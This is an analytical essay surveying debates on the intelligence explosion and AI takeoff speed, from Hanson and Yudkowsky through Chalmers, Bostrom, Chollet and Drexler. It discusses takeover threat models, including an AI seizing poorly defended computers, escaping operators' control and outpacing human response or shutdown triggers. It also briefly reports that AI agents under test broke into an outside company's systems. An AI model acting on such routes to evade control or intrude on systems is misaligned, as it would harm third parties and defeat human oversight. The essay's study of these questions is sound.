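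How far one team can get ahead by keeping its insights secret depends on how large those insights are. If a field makes 1,000 innovations that each raise productivity by 1%, together they raise it about 21,000-fold. A team that makes 100 of them in secret and copies the other 900 from its rivals ends up 2.7 times as productive as they are. That is a large commercial advantage but probably not enough to take over the world. If one of the innovations instead raises productivity a hundredfold, a team that keeps it secret is a hundred times as productive as its rivals.

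Hanson listed other factors that affect the size of the best competitor's lead. The lead tends to grow when competitors start with unequal resources, when early wins make later ones easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink when firms buy from one another, share technical standards or learn each other's secrets. He thought the first successful form of life eliminated all its rivals, while the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely because information leaked more easily. He took this as a good sign for the next big innovation.

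Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage from early wins explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would benefit from early wins more than human teams with tools did.

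Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a brilliant team with a head start can build better tools without becoming dominant. It is weaker evidence about seed AI, because people remained the slowest part of Engelbart's loop. A system that did the research itself would be a better comparison, but none existed in 2008. Yudkowsky's reply is also incomplete, since faster recursion helps one project get far ahead of its rivals only if they can't copy the method in time.

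Hanson's objection is also compatible with an intelligence explosion. If thousands of groups share their innovations, the whole field can accelerate without any one group getting far ahead. He mainly disputes that one small project could take over, and that one insight could make up for thousands of others. His argument has much less bearing on whether AI in general would level off.

### Intel as a self-improving superintelligence

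The software engineer Ramez Naam, who was still a sceptic in 2026, argued in 2010 that superhuman, self-improving intelligence already existed in the form of organisations of people and computers. Intel, for example, uses large teams and powerful computers to design its chips. Better chips give its engineers better computers, which run more detailed simulations and take over more of the design work. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as it got bigger, as Google's did, and Naam concluded that negative feedback tends to limit positive feedback.

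In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes Naam and extends the point. People improve tools with an "enormous conglomerate" of other tools, and each new tool usually joins that collection without replacing it. Chip design already depends on calculations that no person could do. A program that wrote better software than any human would still be one component in this system. Vinding expects that if a million times as many agents began working on software, hardware production and energy would become the next bottlenecks. An intelligence explosion would then depend on whether the whole economy could grow explosively.

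Vinding makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in less than 24 hours of practice. But that practice relied on hardware that engineers had developed over decades and an algorithm that many people had refined over years. In a 100-game chess match against the program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72, so it was clearly better but not unbeatable.

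Naam's example is good evidence that a feedback loop need not produce runaway growth, but revenue is a doubtful measure. A company's revenue can slow because most of its customers have already bought, even while its chips keep improving at the same rate. Intel's loop also depended on human engineers who did not get faster with each generation of chips, and Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to remove exactly that limit. Vinding's bottlenecks are harder to answer because they would remain even without human engineers. They limit an AI that needs new factories and power stations more than one that can find large improvements in its own code.

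### Returns on reinvested thinking

The debate had become an argument over analogies, with one side citing chimpanzees and chain reactions and the other citing Engelbart and Intel. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to restate it as a question about returns. An AI can use its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster computers, which let it think more or better, and it can use that gain to make further improvements. The "return on cognitive reinvestment" is how much new thinking ability it gets for the thinking it puts in.

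If the return on self-improvement stays high, each round of improvement makes a larger one possible. If it drops steeply, the AI makes a few easy improvements and then needs more effort for smaller gains. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the curve it believed in and say which historical observations would prove that curve wrong. He presented these as open questions and did not claim to have measured the return.

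The evidence he considered included Moore's law, chess programs and the evolution of human ancestors. Chess shows why he wanted explicit curves. For decades, programs gained very roughly the same number of rating points from each doubling of computing power. The same data show a sharply falling return if investment is measured in calculations, but steady progress if it is measured in years, because computing power doubled at regular intervals.

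Yudkowsky thought the evolutionary record was evidence against steeply falling returns. Natural selection is a slow, blind process that does not improve as the animals it shapes become more intelligent. Yet over a few million years, it turned brains about the size of a chimpanzee's into human ones. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, so selection should have stopped enlarging them once the extra benefit no longer outweighed these disadvantages, but brains kept growing for a long time. If each small increase in ability had needed ten times as many generations as the one before, the process would have stalled almost at once.

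This argument is better than the comparison with chimpanzees alone because it uses the whole course of the change, not only its end points. It gives some reason to doubt that improvements become drastically harder just below the human level.

But it measures the returns to larger brains in descendants rather than in problem-solving ability. Much of the benefit of a clever brain may have come from outwitting other people, and there a slight advantage over one's neighbours can matter a great deal even if it adds little to the ability to solve problems. Selection could then have kept favouring larger brains while the return in problem-solving fell.

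The evidence from evolution also stops at human ability, since evolution has produced nothing more intelligent. Human brains did not make natural selection work faster, whereas a seed AI would use its gains in intelligence to redesign itself. Yudkowsky regarded this difference as a reason to expect AI to improve faster than brains had. That is plausible if the returns from each redesign do not shrink too much, but evolution provides no evidence on whether they would.

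### How much the argument needs a fast takeoff

By 2017, Yudkowsky was putting less weight on seed AI. He recalled coining the term in 1998 and said he would now talk about "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. He saw recursive self-improvement as only one factor in that growth. He noted that Go programs had recently improved very quickly without anything he would call a seed AI.

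The supplement to the 2025 book calls a fast takeoff through recursive self-improvement "decently likely" but says the book's main claim, that building superintelligence would kill everyone, does not depend on it. The argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. On this view, thresholds and feedback loops affect how soon people must act, and there may be little time left if they wait until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task.

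This makes the position harder to refute with evidence of slow progress. An AI that took thirty years to surpass human ability would fit the argument as well as one that took a week, but an AI that leveled off below human ability would still refute it.

But the speed matters more than the supplement suggests. Ord stresses the chance to learn from weaker systems, and a slow rise would preserve that chance. Anyone who expects the same outcome at either speed therefore needs a separate reason to think the extra years would not be enough.

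## The conditions for takeoff and the lack of time to react, 2010 to 2014

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers set out what would have to be true for AI to rise far above human ability. In 2014, Nick Bostrom asked how long that rise would take and what people could do during it.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

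1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

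Good's 1965 argument started with a machine that already far surpassed every human, so Chalmers's first two premises cover the steps that Good skipped. Chalmers's main reason for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to copy in a computer. In 2010, he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised if it arrived within three decades.

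Chalmers's argument for the step from AI to AI+ relies on an "extendible method", a way of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy would only match the original brain more closely. Chalmers expected ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible.

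The argument depends mostly on the word "easily". If a method is extendible, AI+ follows almost by definition, but the method that first reaches human level may or may not still be easy to improve at that point. Chalmers saw little reason to think that human intelligence lies at a limit. However, a stall near human level would be less surprising for a system that learns from human writing, because people produced everything it learns from.

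### Proportionate gains

Chalmers gets from AI+ to AI++ by repeating Good's step. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, and each machine can design a successor that is better by at least the same amount, then enough steps lead to AI++. Chalmers suggests measuring the steps as ratios and setting AI++ at, for example, 100 times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, that takes 49 generations.

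This assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis has to hold for only one line of machines, and only until that line reaches AI++.

If the gains shrink too quickly, the thesis fails. In Chalmers's example, the gains halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and together never exceed about 21%. That process might well produce an AI+ but never an AI++.

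Which premise fails depends on where ability levels off. A plateau below the average person would make the first premise false. A plateau between the average person and the most intelligent one would make the second false, and a plateau above the most intelligent person but short of AI++ would make the third false. If ability levels off beyond AI++, all three premises can be true. The laws of physics probably set some final limit, as Chalmers accepts, but this is an objection to his conclusion only if the limit is fairly close to human ability.

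Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle to the growth of intelligence itself. He replies that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design. He says the gap between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing comparable. This example only weakly supports the proportionality thesis, which is about machines that are better designers than their makers, because Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing.

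The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his definitions already require each gain to have a minimum size. That answers the logical objection but leaves open whether machines could keep making gains of that size. Chalmers agreed that the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it. David Thorstad later addressed the question of growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

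Chalmers also reported a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a "superteacher" is better than every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including teaching people to teach. Superteachers would therefore train even better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion". Few people would expect one, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit what they can learn. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who accepts Good's has to explain how designing AI differs from teaching. One difference is that an AI designer can change the learner's "brain" as well as the lessons. That removes one limit but doesn't show that the gains would stay proportionate.

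An AI could keep getting better at programming without getting much better at science, diplomacy or war. Even if AI could keep improving, people might ban the work, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was not in its interest. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation or a deliberate effort to prevent the work was most likely to stop an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers also counts a shortage of resources as a defeater. This makes his argument easier to defend, because a loop that stalled for lack of chips or electricity would leave all three premises true. He acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of something, such as energy, but he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+. Since his conclusion applies only if no defeater prevents it, the argument doesn't show whether bottlenecks would stop the loop in practice.

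### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, measures takeoff from the point where AI matches an ordinary adult of 2014 with access to the usual information and tools. It ends when AI is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined, so AI could surpass every individual person well before the end. He distinguishes three speeds:

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do during it |
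|---|---|---|
| Slow | decades or centuries | try different policies, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | months or years | use existing institutions and systems, with little time to build new ones |
| Fast | minutes, hours or days | rely almost entirely on earlier preparations |

Nothing in history supports the two shorter durations. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer still. Bostrom acknowledges this but still considers a slow takeoff improbable. He bases his reasoning on a formula:

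rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If ten equally good researchers raise a system's score by 20 points in a year, each point takes half a researcher-year. If twenty such researchers raise it by 30 points the next year, each point takes two-thirds of a researcher-year, so recalcitrance has risen by a third.

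Recalcitrance is effort divided by progress, so no observation could prove the formula wrong. The formula becomes a prediction only when someone specifies how effort and recalcitrance will change. Recalcitrance is roughly the inverse of Yudkowsky's "return on cognitive reinvestment", since high recalcitrance means a low return.

Suppose AI does all its own design work, so that effort is proportional to its ability, I. The result then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

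| Recalcitrance | Growth rate of I | Result |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion to 1/I | proportional to I² | infinite in finite time |
| stays the same | proportional to I | exponential growth |
| rises in proportion to I | constant | the same gain every year |
| rises in proportion to I² | proportional to 1/I | slower and slower growth, without a ceiling |
| becomes infinite at some level | falls to zero at that level | plateau |

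The first four rows correspond to growth exponents of 2, 1, 0 and −1 in Moravec's equation. Only the last row gives a true plateau.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) uses a model like the one in the third row to argue against an explosion. If effort and recalcitrance both rise steadily with intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear. Benthall claims that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance, but Bostrom writes that developers often make the easiest improvements first, and that takeoff could be fast despite moderately rising recalcitrance if effort grew quickly enough. Even linear growth would leave people very little time to react if an AI gained the equivalent of a thousand human minds every day.

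Bostrom expects effort to grow during takeoff for two reasons. A promising project attracts money and staff, and AI may later reach what he calls the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. Each gain in ability then increases the effort that goes into the next one.

Passing the crossover doesn't necessarily raise the AI's percentage growth rate. Suppose outside researchers supply 100 units of effort, the AI supplies units equal to its ability, and recalcitrance stays at 10. An AI with an ability of 10 gains 11 points a year, or 110%. At the crossover, when its ability is 100, it gains 20 points, or 20%. At 1,000, it gains 110 points, or 11%. The gain in points keeps rising, but the percentage falls towards 10%. By Cunningham and colleagues' standard, this growth isn't accelerating, though it would be if recalcitrance fell as the AI improved.

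A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of this chapter, agreed that a promising project would attract more effort but doubted that it would grow enough to rival the rest of the world in producing useful inputs. Many technologies attract growing effort without any one project reaching that scale, and Bostrom gives no figures to suggest that AI would be different.

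### Why the next step might be easy

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low once AI reaches human ability. One is that the work may change at that point. For example, building the first brain emulation requires large numbers of scanning machines, but improving it is mostly a software problem. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise again once programmers have found the obvious improvements, but by then the system may be far above human level.

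He also discusses Yudkowsky's point that the range of human intelligence may be very narrow. If it is, AI could spend years approaching the bottom of that range and then cross it in a month. The 2018 online essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that a short distance doesn't imply a short time. One reader replied that distance and time should be at least somewhat related, which seems right. Yudkowsky's point is a reason to expect AI to cross the human range faster than it reached it, but it doesn't establish whether that would take days or years.

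Another of Bostrom's examples is an AI with two parts, one that uses specialised techniques and one that reasons generally. While the general part gives worse answers than the specialised part, improving it does nothing for overall performance. Once its answers become better, overall performance suddenly starts rising as fast as the general part has been improving. The 2018 essay calls this argument circular, because the general part must already be improving fast for the takeoff to be fast. That criticism is fair about speed, but the example does show how rapid progress could go unnoticed for a time, which affects whether people get any warning.

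Bostrom also argues that AI might find large resources ready to use, which he calls overhangs. A content overhang is a store of human knowledge that AI can absorb once it reads well enough. He imagines a system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at enormous speed, so that it masters the Library of Congress within weeks and then knows more than any human. A hardware overhang is a supply of computers large enough to run many copies of an AI, or very fast ones, as soon as someone writes the right software.

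The reading group's strong objection to both was that developers would probably have used these resources already. A participant asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This objection has largely held for language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text from the start. Similarly, the 2018 essay argues that any promising AI would already run near the limits of the available hardware.

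But one kind of hardware overhang remains. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the computers that train an automated researcher can then run many copies of it.

Benthall makes a different argument for high recalcitrance, based on how well a system can predict the world. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, starting with better assumptions, or collecting better data. Accuracy can't go beyond perfect, speed depends on the hardware, and a system has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without evidence. Further improvement therefore requires outside hardware and data. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could become superintelligent just by rewriting its code. It is weaker against Bostrom, who expects AI to gain hardware and information from outside, and it doesn't show that the limits are anywhere near human ability.

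The 2018 essay also argues that intelligence can't remove some of the delays in research. Engineers have to make the parts of a complicated system work together, experiments take time to run, and factories and power stations take years to build. These delays make a takeoff of hours or days much less likely, particularly if AI needs new hardware to keep improving. They are weaker evidence against a takeoff of months or years, which could still be too fast for governments to handle.

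### Three months to respond

Bostrom writes that in a fast takeoff, nobody need notice anything unusual "before the game is already lost". The argument behind this is simple:

1. To respond to a takeoff, people have to notice it, agree on what to do and then act.
2. This takes them weeks or months.
3. AI could become too powerful to stop in less time than that.
4. So only preparations made beforehand would help.

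Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a broader version of this case. It predicts that an intelligence explosion will raise many problems at once, far faster than human institutions are designed to handle, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. The argument therefore applies to some takeoffs that Bostrom would call moderate. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord use "fast" for takeoffs that last months, weeks or days, so they would call a three-month takeoff fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

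To see how much the pace matters, suppose people need three months to respond and AI's ability grows by a steady percentage in the meantime:

| Pace | Time to double | Growth during the 3-month response | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 1.19-fold | 3.3 years |
| Ten times as fast | about 5 weeks | 5.7-fold | 4 months |
| A hundred times as fast | under 4 days | about 33 million-fold | 12 days |

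At the slowest pace, people face almost the same AI that first alarmed them. At ten times that pace, they may have designed their response for a much weaker system than the one they face. At a hundred times that pace, 25 doublings occur before they act, and any plan based on the original system is probably useless.

It's hard to say what 33 million times the ability would mean, and AI would probably reach some limit long before that. But a limit would not necessarily give people more time. If AI kept up the hundredfold pace and then stopped at ten times its original ability, it would get there in 12 days, when people would still need more than two and a half months to finish responding. So people could lack time to react even if self-improvement levels off, and they could have enough time even if it keeps accelerating, provided that the early rounds are slow enough for them to act.

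The illustration begins when AI is already close to being dangerous, so it assumes no earlier warning. Suppose AI's ability had doubled every year, and this growth sped up a hundredfold only when AI reached the dangerous level. A system with a sixth of that ability would have appeared more than two and a half years earlier. If people had treated it as a warning, they could have finished a three-month response long before the fast growth began.

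Bostrom doubts that such a warning would be clear. Researchers who wanted to emulate a human brain could first emulate an insect's and then a mouse's, which would show roughly how far they had to go. He thinks the path to other kinds of AI may have no comparable milestones. A company or government might also keep its progress secret. A commenter on the 2018 essay quotes Christiano's reply that a worse version of a technology usually comes before one that works well. Christiano notes that a single AI system may go from useless to excellent in a few days of training, but that what matters is how much better it is than the previous AI.

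The no-time argument also assumes that people have no response ready. Bostrom allows that at the slower end of a fast takeoff, someone might still carry out a simple plan, much as a president can open the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. At the hundredfold pace, AI's ability grows about 21% in a day but less than 1% in an hour, so an automatic system that cut off the AI's computing power within an hour would be stopping almost the same AI that triggered it. Much of the three months would be spent noticing the problem and agreeing what to do, but people can agree on triggers and actions in advance. The difficulty is choosing a trigger that works for a system nobody has seen yet. Bostrom expects that if takeoff turned out to be slow, better solutions would make most of the early preparations obsolete.

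Finally, the argument assumes that nobody can halt the loop once it begins. An AI in a company's data centre needs electricity, chips and permission to keep running, so its operators can halt it if they want to, unless it has escaped their control. Bostrom himself notes that a government could take over or shut down a project that showed signs of takeoff, if it found out in time.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk describes the danger as a chain of conditions in which a superintelligent AI must have or quickly acquire the knowledge it needs, quickly use that knowledge to gain control over the world, and then misuse that control. Luuk argues that the chain usually breaks where the AI needs new knowledge from physical experiments. In his simulation, more intelligent agents are better at choosing which ideas to test,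 but each test takes the same time for every agent. Even an agent that always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

Luuk also added steps that required outside approval. With quick tests, these steps cut a highly intelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The simulation shows how delays can limit the advantage of intelligence, but Luuk assumed fixed test times, so it can't show that real tests would take as long. A more intelligent researcher might learn more from each test or invent a quicker one.

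Luuk exempts purely digital work, where tests can be very quick. This covers much of the self-improvement loop, because an AI can test software improvements on computers. Slow physical experiments are therefore a better reason to doubt that AI could take over the world in a few days than to doubt that its ability could rise quickly. People might have little time to stop that rise but more time to limit what AI does with its new ability.

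*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists two ways in which AI with bad goals might take control of the future. It could destroy humanity rapidly, perhaps after an intelligence explosion, or gradually gain power and resources until people no longer controlled the outcome. The argument that people would have no time to react applies only to the rapid case. In the gradual case, they would have time to respond but might not use it, because each step could look harmless or profitable.

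## The reply that no library or framework would take over the world, 2015 to 2019

In November 2015, Google made TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems, free for anyone to use and change. The World Economic Forum's *Should we be worried by advanced AI?* (2015) discussed the release alongside fears that AI might threaten human existence. The article treated TensorFlow as a kind of virtual assistant that could also search large data sets on request.

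This looked confused to a programmer. TensorFlow is a library, a collection of ready-made code that people use in their own programs. A framework is similar but also sets the overall structure of the program. Suppose someone wants to predict the price of flats. They choose a formula, price = w × floor area, and supply two past sales: a flat of 50 square metres for €100,000 and one of 100 square metres for €200,000. If w starts at 1,000, both predictions are half the real price, so the software raises w, rechecks the errors and repeats this until w reaches 2,000, when it stops. A large neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of one, but the library does the same kind of work.

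A common objection to worries about self-improving AI starts from this description:

1. A machine-learning library fits functions to data.
2. It has no aims. It runs when someone starts it and stops when the fitting is done.
3. A new release makes the fitting faster or easier, or adds new kinds of function, but it doesn't add aims.
4. So no sequence of releases ends with the software taking over the world.

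The objection has an advantage over most arguments in this field because it is about existing software that anyone can read. It also implies, fairly, that anyone who expects a takeover should be able to say what the dangerous release would contain that earlier ones did not.

Some published articles made similar arguments. The Garage's *AI is Not Eating the World (Yet)* looked at the tools that large companies had released, including TensorFlow, and argued that AI was still a set of specialised algorithms. It said that going from playing Go to constructing a building, or even to solving simple equations, would be a tremendous leap. Motherboard's *Its Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI* argued that nobody would create general AI by accident or alone in a mansion, because it would take thousands of researchers decades of work. It cited the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared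 worrying about superintelligent AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars.

These claims are about timing, so they can later stop being true. The library objection is a stronger claim because, if it is right, it will still be right after fifty more years of releases.

### Harmless parts in a larger system

The objection's last step doesn't follow from the others. A computer can play chess even though none of its transistors can, and a library without aims can likewise be part of a system that behaves as if it had aims. AlphaZero learned to choose winning chess moves, although a general machine-learning library contains nothing about winning. Its developers supplied a score, and training produced a function that picks moves likely to raise it.

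This reply only shows that danger is possible. Most things people build from harmless parts are harmless too, so a critic still has to explain which combination would be dangerous and why.

Another reply is that the objection has the wrong target. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried about a system that does AI research, not the library it runs on. In 2015, a defender of the objection could answer that no such system existed. That answer is much weaker now, because AI agents edit and test training code, and in July 2026 agents under test broke into an outside company's systems. The break-in was far short of taking over the world, but it happened even though the libraries the agents ran on had no aims.

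Critics also point out that existing tools are poor evidence about methods nobody has found yet. Even optimists were looking for such methods. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* described researchers trying to combine neural networks, symbolic learning, evolutionary algorithms and other approaches into a "master algorithm" that could learn everything the data contain.

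The point about undiscovered methods is equally true in any year, so it gives no reason to expect a dangerous method soon. It also leaves out how much people could do with the methods they already had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. The software was still fitting a function to data, but the function was much larger and could do many more things, a change that the library's release notes would not have shown.

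Parts of the objection still hold. Software doesn't become dangerous just by getting better, so anyone who predicts a takeover has to describe a particular system, including what its developers trained it to achieve, what it can access and who could switch it off. A library also doesn't improve itself. Engineers write each release, and the previous one helps them only a little. A long series of updates becomes recursive self-improvement only if the software does a growing share of the work of producing each new version.

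### Nowhere to tweak

Maciej Cegłowski (2016) made a related argument against Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a talk of the same name at a web developers' conference in Zagreb. He mostly accepted that the brain is ordinary matter and that computers could become much faster, but he doubted that an AI could keep redesigning itself.

He said AI was succeeding because developers fed enormous amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks, not because algorithms were improving themselves. A trained network was also hard to understand, and short of retraining it on even more data, it had no part that anyone could adjust repeatedly to make it better. He thought a very fast takeoff would need such a part. He compared the problem to that of a brain surgeon, who can't find the part of his own brain that is good at surgery and operate on it repeatedly until he is the greatest surgeon who ever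 lived.

This was a fair description of AI in 2016, and it is still a good reason to doubt that an AI could improve quickly by editing its own network directly. But retraining, the exception Cegłowski allowed, is enough for a self-improvement loop. The system in the RSI-Env experiment trained a better successor on examples it had written, without having to find and change the right part of the old network.

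Retraining does limit how fast an AI could improve itself. In Cegłowski's parody of Bostrom, a robot comedian rebuilds itself over a weekend while its designers are away, and by Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human. If each new version needed a training run of several weeks, the robot could not finish even one by Monday. The need to retrain is therefore an argument against a takeoff of hours or days, but not against one that takes years.

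Cegłowski also complained that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of single minds. He said that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again. They would be as clever as before, but without the factories, suppliers and accumulated skills of a whole civilisation.

### Intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet developed a similar idea in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). His argument was about what intelligence is, not what software libraries can do, even though he created Keras, an open-source library for quick experiments with neural networks (Lex Fridman Podcast, *François Chollet*). Keras gave programmers an easier way to use other libraries, most often TensorFlow.

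In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's summary of his argument. Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, because intelligence always depends on a situation. He described the brain as one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and their culture. He wrote that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does.

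In a simple model, what a researcher can achieve equals the lower of two scores, one for the brain and one for its surroundings. With a brain of 10 and surroundings of 6, the researcher achieves 6, and doubling the brain to 20 changes nothing. An AI that improved only its own "brain" would be limited in the same way until something improved its surroundings.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Yudkowsky, responded to Chollet's charge that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower. Yudkowsky wrote that this was a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human, and that the civilisation of 2017 could look like magic to someone from 1517.

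The difference between 1517 and 2017, like the moon landing, came mostly from accumulated knowledge and tools, as Chollet would expect. But a chimpanzee raised in a human home has books, tools and teachers around it and never becomes an engineer. Both the brain and its surroundings matter, and which one limits progress depends on the case.

In AI research, the surroundings are mostly code, data, published papers, colleagues and computers. An AI starts with access to far more of the written record than any person could read. It can also improve some of its surroundings by writing software or running many copies of itself that share their results, but it can't produce new chips as easily. Chollet's argument, when applied to AI, is therefore about bottlenecks, and its strength depends on how much an AI can achieve with the hardware it already has.

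Chollet's forecast also rules out an intelligence explosion without ruling out machines far more capable than people. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expected human intelligence to keep growing with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace, as science does. If AI also improved linearly, it would not level off. On a scale where human level is 100, an AI that started at 60 and gained 5 points a year would reach human level after eight years and 200 after 28.

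### Improvement spread over many services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought AI could come to improve AI very quickly, but without a machine that rewrites itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued as follows:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
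3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research.

Drexler's argument shows that someone who expects AI to do every human task should also expect it to gradually take over AI research. It doesn't prove that advanced AI will arrive, because Drexler took the first premise as a hypothesis.

Drexler listed parts of AI development that software had already automated. His first example was toolkits for building neural networks, such as TensorFlow and Keras. These toolkits automatically calculate how changing each number in a network would affect its errors, which researchers previously often had to work out by hand. Other programs searched for good settings, better training procedures and better network designs, although people still had to define what to search through. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

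TensorFlow has no aims and will not take over anything, but it shortens the work of building the next system, so it can be a small part of a self-improvement loop. This is the best answer to the library objection because it holds even if the objection is entirely right about libraries.

Drexler called the eventual result "comprehensive AI services". Each service would do a limited task. For example, a translation service takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. It might contain more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Other services would design, test and upgrade the translator. In an EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that this technology base isn't itself an agent, though agents would be among its products.

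Separating development from use also weakens one of Cegłowski's arguments. He expected an AI to need a long childhood because it would have to learn from people and the world at human speed, and because more intelligent animals take longer to grow up. But machines can pool what they learn. In Drexler's example, developers of self-driving cars can collect millions of miles of experience every day and use it to improve the whole fleet. Even if one system had to go through a childhood, its copies would not have to repeat it.

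A loop spread over many services can still be fast. Drexler wrote that basic AI research could become open-ended, recursive and fast while people concentrated on supervising how others used the results. He was therefore closer to Good than to Chollet on acceleration. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about what would do the improving and how dangerous it would be.

Drexler argued that people would have little reason to build self-modifying agents because such agents would offer little that services could not, and this is the doubtful part of his case. Someone who wants a system to earn money for years with hardly any supervision may well prefer a single agent with a broad goal to a collection of services that each need instructions. Drexler also warned that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and could strengthen people with bad intentions. *Comments on Comprehensive AI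 Services* (2019), which drew on several conversations with him, called his ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. At AI companies, the loop now runs through many people, programs and machines, as he expected. But the companies increasingly use general-purpose agents to do the research, and he had thought agents would have no natural role in driving it.

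### From a harmless first step to a harmful last one

A slippery-slope argument claims that a harmless first step makes a harmful last one likely, through intermediate steps with no reliable stopping place. Applied to AI, it might run like this:

1. AI tools help researchers write and test code.
2. The tools save time, so companies give them more of the research.
3. The tools help to build better tools, until people contribute very little.
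4. The resulting systems surpass people, and their owners give them wide access because it is profitable.
5. The systems pursue ends that people don't share, and nobody can stop them.

Drexler accepted something like the first three steps but thought people could avoid the last. Others have found gradual progress reassuring. The blog post *The AI Risk Isn't What You Think* (2017) imagines household robots that begin fairly stupid and understand more with each generation. It predicts that the first general-purpose AIs will have a limited grasp of the world and limited computing power. Gradual progress can therefore look like a slippery slope or like a long period for adjustment, depending on whether people can stop partway.

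The number of steps matters because the uncertainties multiply:

| Chance of each step | All of 5 steps | All of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Someone who thinks each step of the argument is 80% likely should still think the conclusion will probably not happen, but raising each estimate to 95% makes the conclusion likely. People rarely know their own confidence well enough to tell 80% from 95% on questions like these, so the calculation is more useful for exposing overconfidence than for forecasting.

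Each figure must be the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If someone instead gives each step 80% on its own, the chance of all five could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It would be near the top of that range if the steps had a common cause. For example, the second, third and fourth steps would all be more likely if AI research turned out to be easy to automate.

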